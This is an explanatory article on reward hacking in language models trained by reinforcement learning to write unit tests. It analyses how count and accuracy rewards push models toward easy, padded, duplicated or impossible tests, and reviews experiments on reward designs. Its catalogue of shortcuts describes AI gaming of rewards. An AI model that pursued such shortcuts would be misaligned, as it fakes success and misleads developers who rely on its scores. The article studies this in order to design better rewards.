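# Reward hacking in learned test generators: why counting tests or scoring their accuracy invites gaming, and how reward design can reduce it

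## What is a learned test generator, and what is it trained to do?

A learned test generator is a language model trained to write tests for computer programs. It reads a description of a programming task and produces sample inputs, each with the output a correct program should return. Much recent work trains these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many tests, a computer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. People want tests that catch bugs, and the score is a proxy for that. If tests can score highly without catching bugs, training can produce a model that scores very well but catches none.

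Most published experiments are small by current standards. They use open models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and short programming problems, many from coding competitions.

### Tests, reference solutions and faulty programs

A *test case*, or test, is one input together with the output that a correct program should give. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list, one test is [1, 3, 2] → 3. A *test suite* is the set of tests that the generator writes for one task. Many papers call a single test a "unit test", but *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) uses that term for the whole suite.

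Researchers usually check expected outputs by running a *reference solution*, a program they take to be correct. A test is *valid* if its expected output matches the reference solution's output. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, give a stricter definition, under which the task description must allow the input and every correct program must return the expected output. A single reference solution is a practical substitute for "every correct program", but it may contain a bug, or the task may have several right answers, in which case the check can mark a correct expected output as wrong. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, addressed these problems by removing tasks known to have several acceptable answers and by trusting an output only when at least five reference programs ran successfully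 and agreed on it.

Measuring whether tests find bugs also requires some buggy programs. Liang and colleagues took theirs from a dataset of wrong solutions, 5 to 19 for each task. Lee and colleagues had a coding model write eight attempts at each task, and Prasad and colleagues had a language model introduce errors into correct code. For the largest-number task, three faulty programs are enough:

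- Program A keeps a running maximum but starts it at 0, so it goes wrong when every number in the list is negative.
- Program B skips the last element of any list longer than one.
- Program C simply returns the last element.

Here is how the reference solution and the three faulty programs do on five tests.

| Test | Reference | A (starts at 0) | B (skips last) | C (returns last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
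| T1: [5] → 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| T2: [1, 3, 2] → 3 | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| T3: [1, 2, 3] → 3 | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| T4: [-2, -1, -4] → -1 | pass | **fail** | pass | **fail** |
| T5: [-3, -7] → -7 | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |

T1 is a *trivial* test because it is valid but the faulty programs also pass it. T2, T3 and T4 each produce at least one *detection*, meaning that a faulty program fails a valid test. (Some papers say that the test "kills" or "attacks" the program.) T5 is invalid because it expects -7, but the largest number in its list is -3. Program B correctly returns -3 but fails. This is a *false detection*, a failure caused only by a wrong expected output. Program C incorrectly returns -7 but passes.

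### What a useful test needs

A useful test needs a correct expected output, and it needs an input on which faulty programs go wrong. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, put both conditions into formulas. Write x for the input, y for the expected output, G for the reference solution and P for the program under test. In slightly simplified notation:

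$$\text{Valid}(x,y) = 1 \text{ if } G(x) = y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$\text{Detect}(P,x,y) = 1 \text{ if } \text{Valid}(x,y) = 1 \text{ and } P(x) \neq y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The second formula includes the first because, without the validity condition, a generator could "detect" every program by writing nonsense as the expected output.

Finding an input that exposes a faulty program can be hard even for a simple task. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a program must find the smallest light radius that lets the lanterns along a street leave no dark spot. One faulty program checks the gaps between lanterns and the stretch after the last lantern, but not the stretch before the first. It passes all the public tests. To expose it, a test has to bunch the lanterns at the far end. For example, on a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, the right answer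 is 8, but the faulty program returns 1. Nothing in the task description points to this input, so Tang and colleagues let their test generator read the candidate program as well.

The generator must also work out the expected output itself, because in use it has no reference solution to consult. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that this can be easier than writing the program. For example, anyone can see that -1 is the largest of -2, -1 and -4 without writing an algorithm. But the inputs that expose bugs tend to be edge cases, and Prasad and colleagues found that untrained models had more trouble predicting the outputs for those inputs. A generator can therefore get better at choosing inputs that expose bugs while getting worse at predicting outputs, or the reverse.

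### Why researchers train models to write tests

One reason to train a test generator is that coding models learn from tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for software, describes the results of running a program as the most faithful reward for code generation wherever compiler or test feedback exists. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training system that ran the model's programs for competition problems against a predefined set of tests and rewarded correct answers. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge on reasoning tasks because it had observed that such judges are easy to exploit in large-scale training. Tests seem harder to exploit, but writing good ones takes a lot of work. A trained generator could supply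 tests for tasks that have none, and several groups have already used generated tests to train coding models.

Tests also help to choose between programs. In *best-of-N selection*, a coding model writes N programs for one task and the system keeps the one that passes the most generated tests. If B(j, k) is 1 when program j passes test k and 0 when it fails, the score of program j over m tests is

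$$R_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m} B(j,k)$$

Wang and colleagues used 16 programs and 16 tests per task. The method still works when some tests are invalid, because a wrong expected output seldom matches what a wrong program returns. They warn that this stops being true when too many tests are invalid or when the output can take only two values. The method also fails when every program passes the whole suite, because the scores then tie.

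Lee and colleagues measured how much the choice of test writer affects program selection. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write 32 programs for each of 945 competition problems. Without selection, about 8% of the programs passed all of the benchmark's own tests. Selecting programs with tests from an untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised this to 9.8%, and using tests from the same small model after reinforcement learning raised it to 14.9%. Selecting with the benchmark's own tests gave 20.3%, so training closed about half of the gap between the small model's tests and the benchmark's.

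The third use is debugging, where bad tests can do harm. A model repairing a faulty program may stop too early if the program passes the generated test, or change correct code if the test's expected output is wrong. Prasad and colleagues describe both failures. To limit the damage, their debugging procedure generates several tests and keeps an edit only if the program then passes more of them. On a hard set of 170 faulty programs, this procedure with a trained test generator raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 12.9 percentage points over debugging without tests. They trained the generator on worked examples, without reinforcement learning.

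Experiments on larger codebases gave similar results. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave real bug reports from software projects to a repair agent, a model that can explore files and run commands over many steps, and let it revise its fixes in response to generated tests. The agent resolved 61.2% of the issues without generated tests. Tests from a stronger model raised this to 65.3%, but tests from an untrained version of the agent's own underlying model lowered it to 57.3%, so adding tests does not help in itself. After the test writer and repair agent were trained separately, the pair resolved 72.6%. Much of that last gain came from better repair, since the trained repair agent resolved 68.3% with no tests, and the full system also used more computation.

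### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to obtain a high numerical reward, so it doesn't need examples of good answers. This suits test generation because a task has no single right test suite to copy, and a computer can run any suite the model writes and compute a reward from the results.

Many of these experiments use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, usually trains a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares several answers to the same task. It works roughly as follows.

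1. The model writes a group of answers to one task. For a test generator, each answer might be a whole suite. Liang and colleagues sampled eight suites per task, and DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a reward, r₁ to r_G, where G is the size of the group.
3. The training system converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how far the answer lies above or below the group's average:

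$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. An update to the model makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

Suppose four suites earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about -1, -0.33, -0.33 and 1.67. Training pushes the model towards the fourth suite and away from the other three. Doubling all four rewards, or adding 10 to each, would not change the advantages, because they depend only on the relative differences within the group.

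If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this happens whenever all the samples succeed or all of them fail. Rare successes, however, are strongly reinforced. If one answer in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when four of the eight succeed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight on groups where most answers earn the same reward as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation.

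The standard form of GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. When a suite of five tests receives a high reward because one of them caught a bug, training reinforces the four that caught nothing as much as the one that did.

### Reward hacking

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, collects cases of *reward hacking* from across machine learning and defines it as a model finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A well-known case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers rewarded a program for its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course but scored on average 20% more than human players.

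Training optimized for the score, which was a poor measure of racing, so the behavior required no intention to cheat. Dharna and colleagues connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

They distinguish two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. In CoastRunners, the reward itself was flawed, because the boat's behaviour was allowed by the scoring rules but didn't serve the intended purpose. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the model uses a bug or omission in its environment to get around the task. A test generator could collect a reward for writing valid tests that catch nothing, or it could exploit an error in the software that runs the tests. Fixing the first problem means changing what earns a reward, while the second requires repairing the software. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also distinguishes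 reward hacking, which exploits a reward or a measurement, from "specification gaming", a broader term for satisfying the letter of any instruction while missing its point.

Rewards for test generators can easily go wrong because a test has several properties that are easy to confuse. A test can run without errors, have a correct expected output, exercise a large part of the program, or catch a bug. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that a reward for one of these properties does not directly show that another has improved.

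The largest-number task is enough to see the problem. Imagine that a generator, asked for tests, samples three suites:

- The **easy** suite contains only T1, [5] → 5.
- The **padded** suite contains ten one-element lists, from [1] → 1 to [10] → 10. All ten tests are valid, and programs A, B and C pass every one.
- The **searching** suite contains T2, T3, T4 and T5. Between them, its three valid tests catch all three faulty programs, but T5 has a wrong expected output.

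A programmer looking for bugs would want the searching suite, preferably with T5 corrected. That preference can affect GRPO training only through the reward, and GRPO will push the model towards whichever of the three suites gets the highest reward.

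## Why do rewards for the number or accuracy of tests invite gaming?

The two simplest ways to score a test suite are to count its valid tests and to work out what share of its tests are valid. If a suite contains n tests and V of them are valid, the *count reward* and the *accuracy reward* are

$$R_{\text{count}} = V \qquad\qquad R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{V}{n}$$

Both rewards take little compute, but neither formula uses faulty programs. Here are the three suites' scores for the largest-number task and the number of faulty programs each suite's valid tests catch.

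| Suite | Tests | Valid | Count reward | Accuracy reward | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Padded | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Searching | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 of 3 |

The count reward ranks the searching suite far behind the padded suite, and the accuracy reward ranks it last. Correcting the wrong output in T5 would give the searching suite a count score of 4, still well behind the padded suite, and an accuracy score of 1.0, tied with two suites that catch nothing.

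### The highest-scoring strategies

A generator can't be certain of its expected outputs, so suppose that test i is valid with probability p_i. The expected accuracy is then the average of these probabilities:

$$E[R_{\text{acc}}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Adding a test that is less certain than the current average lowers the score. Suppose the generator gets the output right 99% of the time for T1, 95% for T2 and T3, and 80% for T4, which has three negative numbers. T1 alone earns 0.99 on average. Adding T2 lowers this to 0.97, and submitting all four tests lowers it to 0.92. The best strategy is to submit a single test, using the input with the most predictable output. Lee and colleagues point out that a suite with one trivial test would score highly if the reward were simply the share of valid tests, so they changed the formula.

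The accuracy reward measures what is called *precision* in web search, the share of returned results that are correct. It ignores *recall*, the share of things worth finding that the search found. A search engine that returns only one page has perfect precision if that page is good, however many other good pages it misses. For a test suite, recall would be the share of faulty programs it catches.

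Accuracy works better as a reward when somebody else sets the questions. If a model trains on a fixed list of maths problems, it has to solve more of them to raise its accuracy. A test generator writes both the input (the question) and the expected output (the answer), so it can raise its accuracy either by getting better at working out outputs or by choosing inputs whose outputs are easier to work out. Liang and colleagues write that a model that appears more accurate "may simply ask itself easier questions".

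The accuracy reward doesn't discourage every useful test. Liang and colleagues note that an input can be both easy and revealing. T2, for example, catches program C and is hardly more difficult than T1. The reward doesn't favor either of two equally easy tests. It discourages useful tests when the revealing inputs have less predictable outputs, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *ATGen* that they often do.

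Checking each test against several correct programs measures validity more reliably, but it doesn't change the incentive. Wang and colleagues, whose method CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests, warn against rewarding a test merely because all the correct programs pass it. They expect this to produce trivial or overly permissive tests, since the surest way to let every correct program pass is to check very little. Hard tasks may create another loophole. If the coding model has produced no correct programs, every test meets the condition, unless the training system skips such tasks.

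The count reward leads to a different strategy. Its expected value is the sum of the probabilities:

$$E[R_{\text{count}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Each further test adds its probability of being valid, p_i, to the expected reward, and invalid tests carry no penalty, so the generator should keep writing tests until it runs out of space. Even guessing raises the reward. If a task has only the answers "yes" and "no", the generator can write every input twice, once with each answer, and be sure of one valid test per pair.

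An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty c for each invalid test, which makes the reward V - c(n - V). One more test then changes the expected reward by

$$p_i - c(1 - p_i)$$

which is positive when

$$p_i > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Here is what each test would add, on average, with the invented probabilities from above.

| Penalty c | Test pays if p_i exceeds | T1 (99%) | T2 or T3 (95%) | T4 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
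| 0 | 0 | +0.99 | +0.95 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.98 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| 9 | 0.90 | +0.90 | +0.50 | -1.00 |
| 49 | 0.98 | +0.50 | -1.50 | -9.00 |

A penalty of 1 is enough to discourage wild guessing and make the yes-or-no trick worthless. Larger penalties remove the hardest tests first. At c = 9, writing T4, the only one of these tests that catches program A, no longer raises the expected reward, and at c = 49 only the trivial test remains. The threshold always stays below 1, so no penalty of this kind can stop the generator from padding the suite with tests whose outputs it is almost certain of.

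Rewarding a total caused problems in automated testing before language models were used for it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated worker to walk in ways that made a mobile robot collide with it. At each moment the worker received up to 1 point for being near the moving robot, and a collision was worth 100 to 200 points. One version of the reward added up all the points, and the other counted only the highest single value. The highest-value version found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 configurations, while the total version did so in 19. The researchers warn that a test agent can "farm" small intermediate rewards instead of working towards the event the test is meant to provoke. A test generator can collect small rewards in the same way by producing valid but trivial tests.

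### How GRPO magnifies small differences

The searching suite's accuracy is only 0.25 below that of the other two, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.75 into advantages of about 0.71, 0.71 and -1.41. Under the count reward, the advantages are 1.38 for the padded suite, -0.43 for the searching suite and -0.95 for the easy suite. Both rewards therefore train the model away from the searching suite.

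Narrowing the gap barely changes the advantage. Suppose the third suite had 100 tests and 99 of them were valid. Its accuracy would be 0.99, but its advantage would still be about -1.41, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. In a group of eight suites where seven score 1.0 and one scores lower, the lower one's advantage is about -2.65 whether it lost half a point or a hundredth of a point. Implementations usually add a constant such as 0.0001 to the standard deviation, but this only matters when the gap is nearly that small.

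Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect for models that recommend films in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, and the same mathematics applies to test generators. In groups of eight where every reward is 0 or 1, the scaling can differ between groups by a factor of at most 1.51, excluding groups where all the rewards are equal. Fractional rewards have no such limit. For example, if the reward for a film is the share of 40 people who recommended it, a film that one person named can earn the same advantage as a film that all 40 named. One of their training runs with a fractional reward became unstable, but another trained normally once they controlled the length of the lists, so they treat the mathematical result as a worst case. The accuracy of a suite with several tests is also a fraction, so one invalid test in a long suite can be penalised as heavily as a suite in which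 every test is invalid.

The same scaling affects rewards that combine accuracy with a better measure. Liang and colleagues note that a term in a combined reward matters only if it differs between the suites in a group. When a bug is so hard to find that none of the eight suites catches it, the detection term is equal for all of them, so the accuracy term alone determines which suites training reinforces, however small its weight.

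Some versions of the method leave out the division. In one of them, Dr. GRPO, the advantage is just the reward minus the group average (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). A gap of 0.01 then produces an advantage a hundred times smaller than a gap of 1. This weakens the push towards easy tests but doesn't change its direction.

Once a generator has settled on easy tests, an accuracy reward gives it little reason to leave them. A suite with one test scores either 1 or 0. If each suite scores 1 with probability p, the chance that all G suites in a group get the same score is

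$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bay and Yearick call such groups silent because the model learns nothing from them. With eight suites per group, about 66% of groups are silent when the generator is right 95% of the time, and about 92% when it is right 99% of the time. In the remaining groups, training pushes the model away from the suites that failed, which are more likely to have tested something difficult.

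### Paying whenever a program fails

These rewards ignore bugs. An alternative is to reward the generator whenever a candidate program fails one of its tests, but unless the expected output is checked, this also rewards invalid tests. For example, programs A and B both fail the invalid test T5, [-3, -7] → -7, so T5 scores two failures out of three. That ties with T4, the best valid test, and beats T2 and T3, which score one failure each.

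The generator can score even higher by changing the expected output to 1,000. All three faulty programs then fail, but so would a correct one. Writing such a test takes no understanding of the task, and it works against any program that doesn't return 1,000. The best strategy under this reward is therefore to write tests with wrong expected outputs. Liang and colleagues don't count failures on invalid tests because a false assertion "could manufacture an apparent kill".

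Adding an accuracy reward does not solve the problem, because different tests in the suite can earn the two parts of the reward. Suppose the reward is the accuracy plus the share of programs that fail at least one test, valid or not. The searching suite earns 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. Now add one nonsense test to the padded suite. Ten of its eleven tests are valid and all three programs fail the eleventh, so it earns 0.91 + 1 = 1.91 without catching any bugs. A searching suite with no mistakes would earn 2, so a generator that never got an output wrong would gain nothing from padding and nonsense tests. A real generator makes mistakes on hard inputs, so it can earn more by using them.

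The remedy is to check each test before counting the failures it causes. In *ATGen*, the generator earns the reward for breaking a program only if the expected output is correct. Lee and colleagues discard invalid tests and then count the programs that fail the remaining ones. In *Code-A1*, where a model that writes tests competes with a model that writes programs, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead replace a wrong expected output with the reference solution's answer. This prevents a wrong answer from making a good program look faulty. But the generator can then earn something for a revealing input even when it got the output wrong, so they add a separate reward for validity. They report having to balance the two rewards, because too much weight on validity encourages trivial tests and too little risks invalid ones.

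### A catalogue of shortcuts

Each of the shortcuts below exploits a particular term in the reward. The examples again use the largest-number task.

| Shortcut | What the generator writes | Term that pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| One easy test | [5] → 5 and nothing more | Share of valid tests |
| Padding | [1] → 1, [2] → 2, [3] → 3 and so on | Number of valid tests |
| Duplicates | [5] → 5, many times over | Number of valid tests |
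| Copied examples | A test taken from the task description | Number or share of valid tests |
| Empty assertions | A check that the program returns something | Coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run |
| Stacked assertions | Many checks crammed into one test | Bonus for thorough-looking checks |
| Impossible tests | [-3, -7] → 1,000 | Number or share of programs that fail |

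Duplicating tests is the crudest way to inflate their number, and models do it even without a reward for it. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had CodeRM-8B, an existing test-writing model, write 20 tests for each of a set of short Python problems. They evaluated the tests on *mutants*, copies of a program with one small fault inserted. Roughly the first five tests caught more than 85% of the mutants that the whole suite caught. About 60% of the later assertions covered parts of the program where earlier tests had already caught all the mutants. Some repeated the same assertion, such as f(2) = 4, and others made trivial changes to the input. Rewarding the number of tests would reinforce this tendency.

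Exact duplicates are easy to filter out. *Code-A1* treats a test as valid only if no other test in the suite makes the same function call. This rule also blocks the trick of submitting both "yes" and "no" as expected outputs for one input. But it doesn't filter out tests like [1] → 1 and [2] → 2, which make different calls but check the same thing.

Programming tasks often come with worked examples, and a generator can earn reward by copying them because their outputs are almost certain to be correct. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give no reward for a test that appears among those examples. They describe this filter as conservative because it blocks only exact copies. A generator could still change one number in an example whose answer is obvious. Liang and colleagues prevented the copying of recognisable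 examples by removing them from the task description before giving it to the generator.

A generator that writes its tests as code and decides what to check can write empty assertions. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only that f(x) is not None, meaning that the function returned something. Running this test may execute much of the function and so earn a high coverage score, yet most faulty versions of the function would pass. A reward for validity alone would also favor this test, because the reference solution passes it.

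Rewarding better-looking assertions also invites gaming. Zhu and colleagues give a small bonus for specific checks, such as strict equality, and had to cap it so that the generator could not earn more by adding assertions. The bonus also applies only to tests that catch a new mutant.

Some tests, such as [-3, -7] → 1,000, are impossible to pass because the expected answer is wrong, and a reference solution exposes them immediately. *Code-A1* also warns about tests that are so difficult that they no longer help the coding model learn. If none of the model's programs can pass, the whole group gives the model no learning signal, but the test generator still receives its full reward for making them fail.

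Some tests pass the validity check even though they require something the task doesn't. For example, the largest-number task doesn't specify an answer for an empty list. If the reference solution happens to return "None" for it, a test that expects "None" counts as valid, and a program that returns 0 counts as faulty. *LLM-Based Test Generation* warns that checking against a reference assumes that the test ignores such incidental behaviour, and recommends rewards that improve detection while limiting how often tests reject behaviour the task permits.

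### Accuracy is necessary but not sufficient

One could object that accuracy is worth rewarding anyway, since a test with a wrong expected output is useless or worse. That is true, and a result from Xu and colleagues makes it possible to see how much accuracy contributes. They consider best-of-N selection. Let α be the probability that a test is invalid. Let δ be the probability that a test is valid and catches a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. If at least one of the N programs is correct, the K tests are independent and δ is greater than α, then

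$$\Pr[\text{a wrong program wins}] \le (N-1)\, e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

So the reliability of the selection depends on the difference between δ and α. An accuracy reward reduces α, which helps if δ is already substantial. For example, with 16 programs, 160 tests and δ = 0.30, the formula gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of picking a wrong program if 5% of the tests are invalid, and about 1% if none are.

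But accuracy can't make up for a lack of detection. With no invalid tests (α = 0) and a detection rate of δ = 0.05, the formula gives no useful guarantee at 160 tests, and lowering the limit to 1% would take almost 6,000. With trivial tests, both α and δ are zero, and the system has to guess.

There is also a practical reason to reward accuracy first. Xu and colleagues found that when they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model only for valid tests that broke a given program, it received almost no reward for long periods because its tests seldom met both conditions. They therefore trained in two stages. The first rewarded any valid test that the generator had not copied, until roughly 75% of its tests were valid. The second rewarded only valid tests that exposed a faulty program. They acknowledge that the first-stage reward alone can still encourage trivial tests.

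Rewarding accuracy alone can improve bug detection, as it did in one experiment by Liang and colleagues, because a generator that gets more outputs right wastes fewer of the bug-revealing inputs it finds. But the generator can earn the same reward by avoiding those inputs, and a rise in accuracy doesn't show which of the two happened.

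## Do trained generators really choose easier tests?

Writing easy tests may be the best strategy under an accuracy reward, but training doesn't always find the best strategy. It starts from a model with existing tendencies, changes it in small steps, and stops after a limited number of steps. Only experiments can show whether generators drift towards easy tests in practice.

Xu and colleagues had their generator write one test at a time because they thought rewarding a suite for its number of correct tests or its accuracy could lead to reward hacking. They didn't train a generator on either reward to test this.

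Three other groups trained the same model under different rewards and compared the results. None of them let the generator decide how many tests to write. Li and colleagues (*ATGen*) asked for one test per answer, while Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues (*Code-A1*) asked for five. Wang and colleagues fixed the number to keep the generator from writing only one test or far too many. These experiments therefore don't show whether a generator that could choose the number would submit one easy test or pad its suite with dozens. They test the narrower prediction that a generator rewarded for validity will choose inputs whose outputs are easier to work out.

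### Missed opportunities

Liang and colleagues published the most detailed comparison in September 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to read a problem statement and write five tests without seeing any program. They trained it on 506 tasks and evaluated it on 142 others. In the prompt, they told the model to choose inputs that expose wrong programs and not to spend every test on easy cases, so a reward that favoured easy tests had to counteract these instructions.

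Their measures separate the choice of input from the prediction of the output. For one task, let W be the set of faulty programs. Let P be the faulty programs that the suite's inputs could expose if somebody supplied the correct outputs, and let E be those that the suite's valid tests actually catch. Then

$$\text{input kill} = \frac{|P|}{|W|} \qquad\qquad \text{full kill} = \frac{|E|}{|W|}$$

Full kill is the detection rate in the usual sense. Input kill is what it would be if the generator never got an output wrong. *Oracle conversion* is the share of these opportunities that the generator turns into detections, added up over all tasks:

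$$\text{conversion} = \frac{\sum |E|}{\sum |P|}$$

("Oracle" is the software-testing word for whatever supplies the correct output.)

Liang and colleagues illustrate the counting with a suite of two tests. The first input could expose faulty programs a and b, and the second could expose b and c, but only the first test has a correct expected output. The suite catches two of the three programs it could have caught, so its conversion is 2/3. It misses only c, because the first test catches b. If the task has five faulty programs, the input kill is 60% and the full kill is 40%.

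Conversion alone can't measure quality. A generator that finds one obvious bug and predicts the output correctly has a conversion of 100%, however many other bugs it misses.

### Three rewards for one model

Each of the three rewards starts from the same base. In slightly changed notation, it is

$$R_{\text{NoKill}} = 0.05F + 0.05Q + 0.15U + 0.25C - 0.10L$$

F is 1 if the response follows the required format, and Q is a score for writing five different tests. U is the share of the five inputs on which the reference programs run and agree, and C is the share of the five tests that are valid. L is a penalty for very long responses. The other two rewards add terms for detection, where K is the full kill and O the input kill:

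$$R_{\text{FullKill-only}} = R_{\text{NoKill}} + 0.25K$$

$$R_{\text{Additive}} = R_{\text{NoKill}} + 0.25K + 0.25O$$

The two-test example shows what the last term does. Suppose the generator replaces its second test, the one with the wrong output, with an easy valid test. One more of the five tests is now valid, which adds 0.05 to the NoKill reward. The FullKill-only reward rises by the same amount, since the wrong test wasn't catching anything. Under the Additive reward, the suite also loses its chance of exposing program c. With five faulty programs, this lowers the reward by exactly 0.05, so the generator gains nothing by replacing the revealing input.

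NoKill is close to an accuracy reward, but it already fixes the suite size at five. Liang and colleagues divide by five even if the generator writes fewer tests, so a response with one valid test earns 0.14 in total, while a response with five earns 0.50. Tests beyond the fifth don't count, so the only shortcut left is to choose easier inputs.

Liang and colleagues trained three generators with each reward, using different random seeds, and evaluated all of them after 50 updates. These are the averages, in per cent.

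| Generator | Valid tests | Input kill | Full kill | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.59 | 24.06 | 12.23 | 49.70 |
| NoKill | 47.04 | 21.60 | 14.36 | 65.89 |
| FullKill-only | 45.59 | 23.59 | 14.19 | 59.48 |
| Additive | 40.66 | 24.43 | 13.67 | 55.73 |

The NoKill generators' inputs became less revealing, as expected from their incentives. Their input kill fell in all three runs, with an overall drop of 2.46 points, or about a quarter of a program for a task with ten faulty programs. These generators still caught more faulty programs than the untrained model, and slightly more than the Additive generators, whose inputs were better, because they got many more outputs right.

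An accuracy reward that ignored bugs still improved bug detection. The untrained model had missed half of the detections that its inputs made possible, so it had more to gain from better outputs than to lose from easier inputs. The Additive reward kept the inputs capable of revealing bugs. Its generators reached 254 combinations of a task and a faulty program that the NoKill generators did not, but their valid tests caught only about a third of them.

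The evidence is stronger for the drop in input kill than for the ranking by full kill. The best NoKill run had an input kill of 22.94%, lower than the worst run under either of the other rewards (23.19% for FullKill-only and 23.47% for Additive). The full kill ranges overlap, at 13.60% to 15.09% for NoKill and 11.92% to 14.77% for Additive, and Additive did better with the first of the three seeds. The 0.69-point gap between the averages is small compared with that spread, so the three rewards probably produced generators that catch about equally many bugs.

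Malformed responses lower the untrained model's scores. That model produced no usable test for 12 of the 142 tasks, each of which counts as zero, while the trained generators almost always produced a usable test. Dividing each score by the share of tasks with a usable test gives an input kill of about 26.3% for the untrained model, 21.7% for NoKill and 24.7% for Additive. After this adjustment, even the Additive generators chose slightly less revealing inputs than the untrained model did, and NoKill's gain in full kill shrinks from 2.1 points to about 1. The adjustment is rough because the 12 missing tasks may have been unusual.

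Liang and colleagues trained only the Additive runs further, to 75 updates. The average input kill rose to 25.27% and the full kill to 14.15%, still just short of what NoKill had reached at 50 updates. Full kill improved in only one of the three runs, and one of the others began to produce overlong, broken responses on nine tasks. The team chose 75 updates after looking at one run's results on the evaluation tasks, which could make the later figures better than they would be on fresh tasks.

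### Easier inputs or better answers?

NoKill's higher accuracy could mean that its generators chose inputs whose outputs were easier to predict, or that the rewards for detection made the other generators worse at predicting outputs. Results on the most revealing inputs, those that could each expose more than half of a task's faulty programs, fit either explanation. On these inputs, the NoKill generators got 10 of 25 outputs right, while the Additive generators got 3 of 27.

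To separate the two, Liang and colleagues ran a crossover experiment on 64 tasks from the training pool. They kept the inputs that each trained generator had chosen, discarded its outputs, and had all three generators produce new outputs for every set of inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs, averaged over the three seeds, and the input kill of each set of inputs.

| Measure (%) | NoKill's inputs | FullKill-only's inputs | Additive's inputs |
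|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs when NoKill answers | 62.71 | 59.64 | 56.23 |
| Correct outputs when FullKill-only answers | 64.07 | 59.17 | 57.99 |
| Correct outputs when Additive answers | 63.33 | 59.88 | 55.76 |
| Input kill | 18.91 | 20.92 | 20.67 |

Changing which generator answers the same inputs (down a column) makes a difference of at most 2.2 points. Changing the inputs given to the same generator (across a row) matters more. The NoKill generators dropped from 62.71% on their own inputs to 56.23% on the Additive generators' inputs.

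The clearest comparison is between NoKill and FullKill-only. FullKill-only's inputs were 3.81 points harder than NoKill's, averaged over the three generators that answered them, and they were harder with every seed. When both generators answered the same inputs, FullKill-only was 1.18 points more accurate, and it did better with every seed. NoKill's higher accuracy on its own inputs therefore came from choosing easier ones, and ranking the two by that accuracy alone would wrongly make NoKill look like the better predictor of outputs.

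On these 64 tasks, adding the reward for input kill made the Additive inputs another 2.90 points harder than the FullKill-only inputs, but no better at revealing bugs. The Additive generators were also 0.83 points less accurate than the FullKill-only generators when answering identical inputs. The generator can apparently trade accuracy for harder inputs without finding more bugs.

The crossover didn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of NoKill's rise from 28.59% to 47.04% came from easier inputs. The Additive results suggest that some of the improvement in output prediction was real, because those generators raised the share of valid tests by 12 points while keeping their input kill at about the untrained level. But two sets of inputs with the same input kill can still differ in how hard their outputs are to predict, and part of the 12 points came from producing fewer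 malformed responses.

### Rewarding only successful attacks

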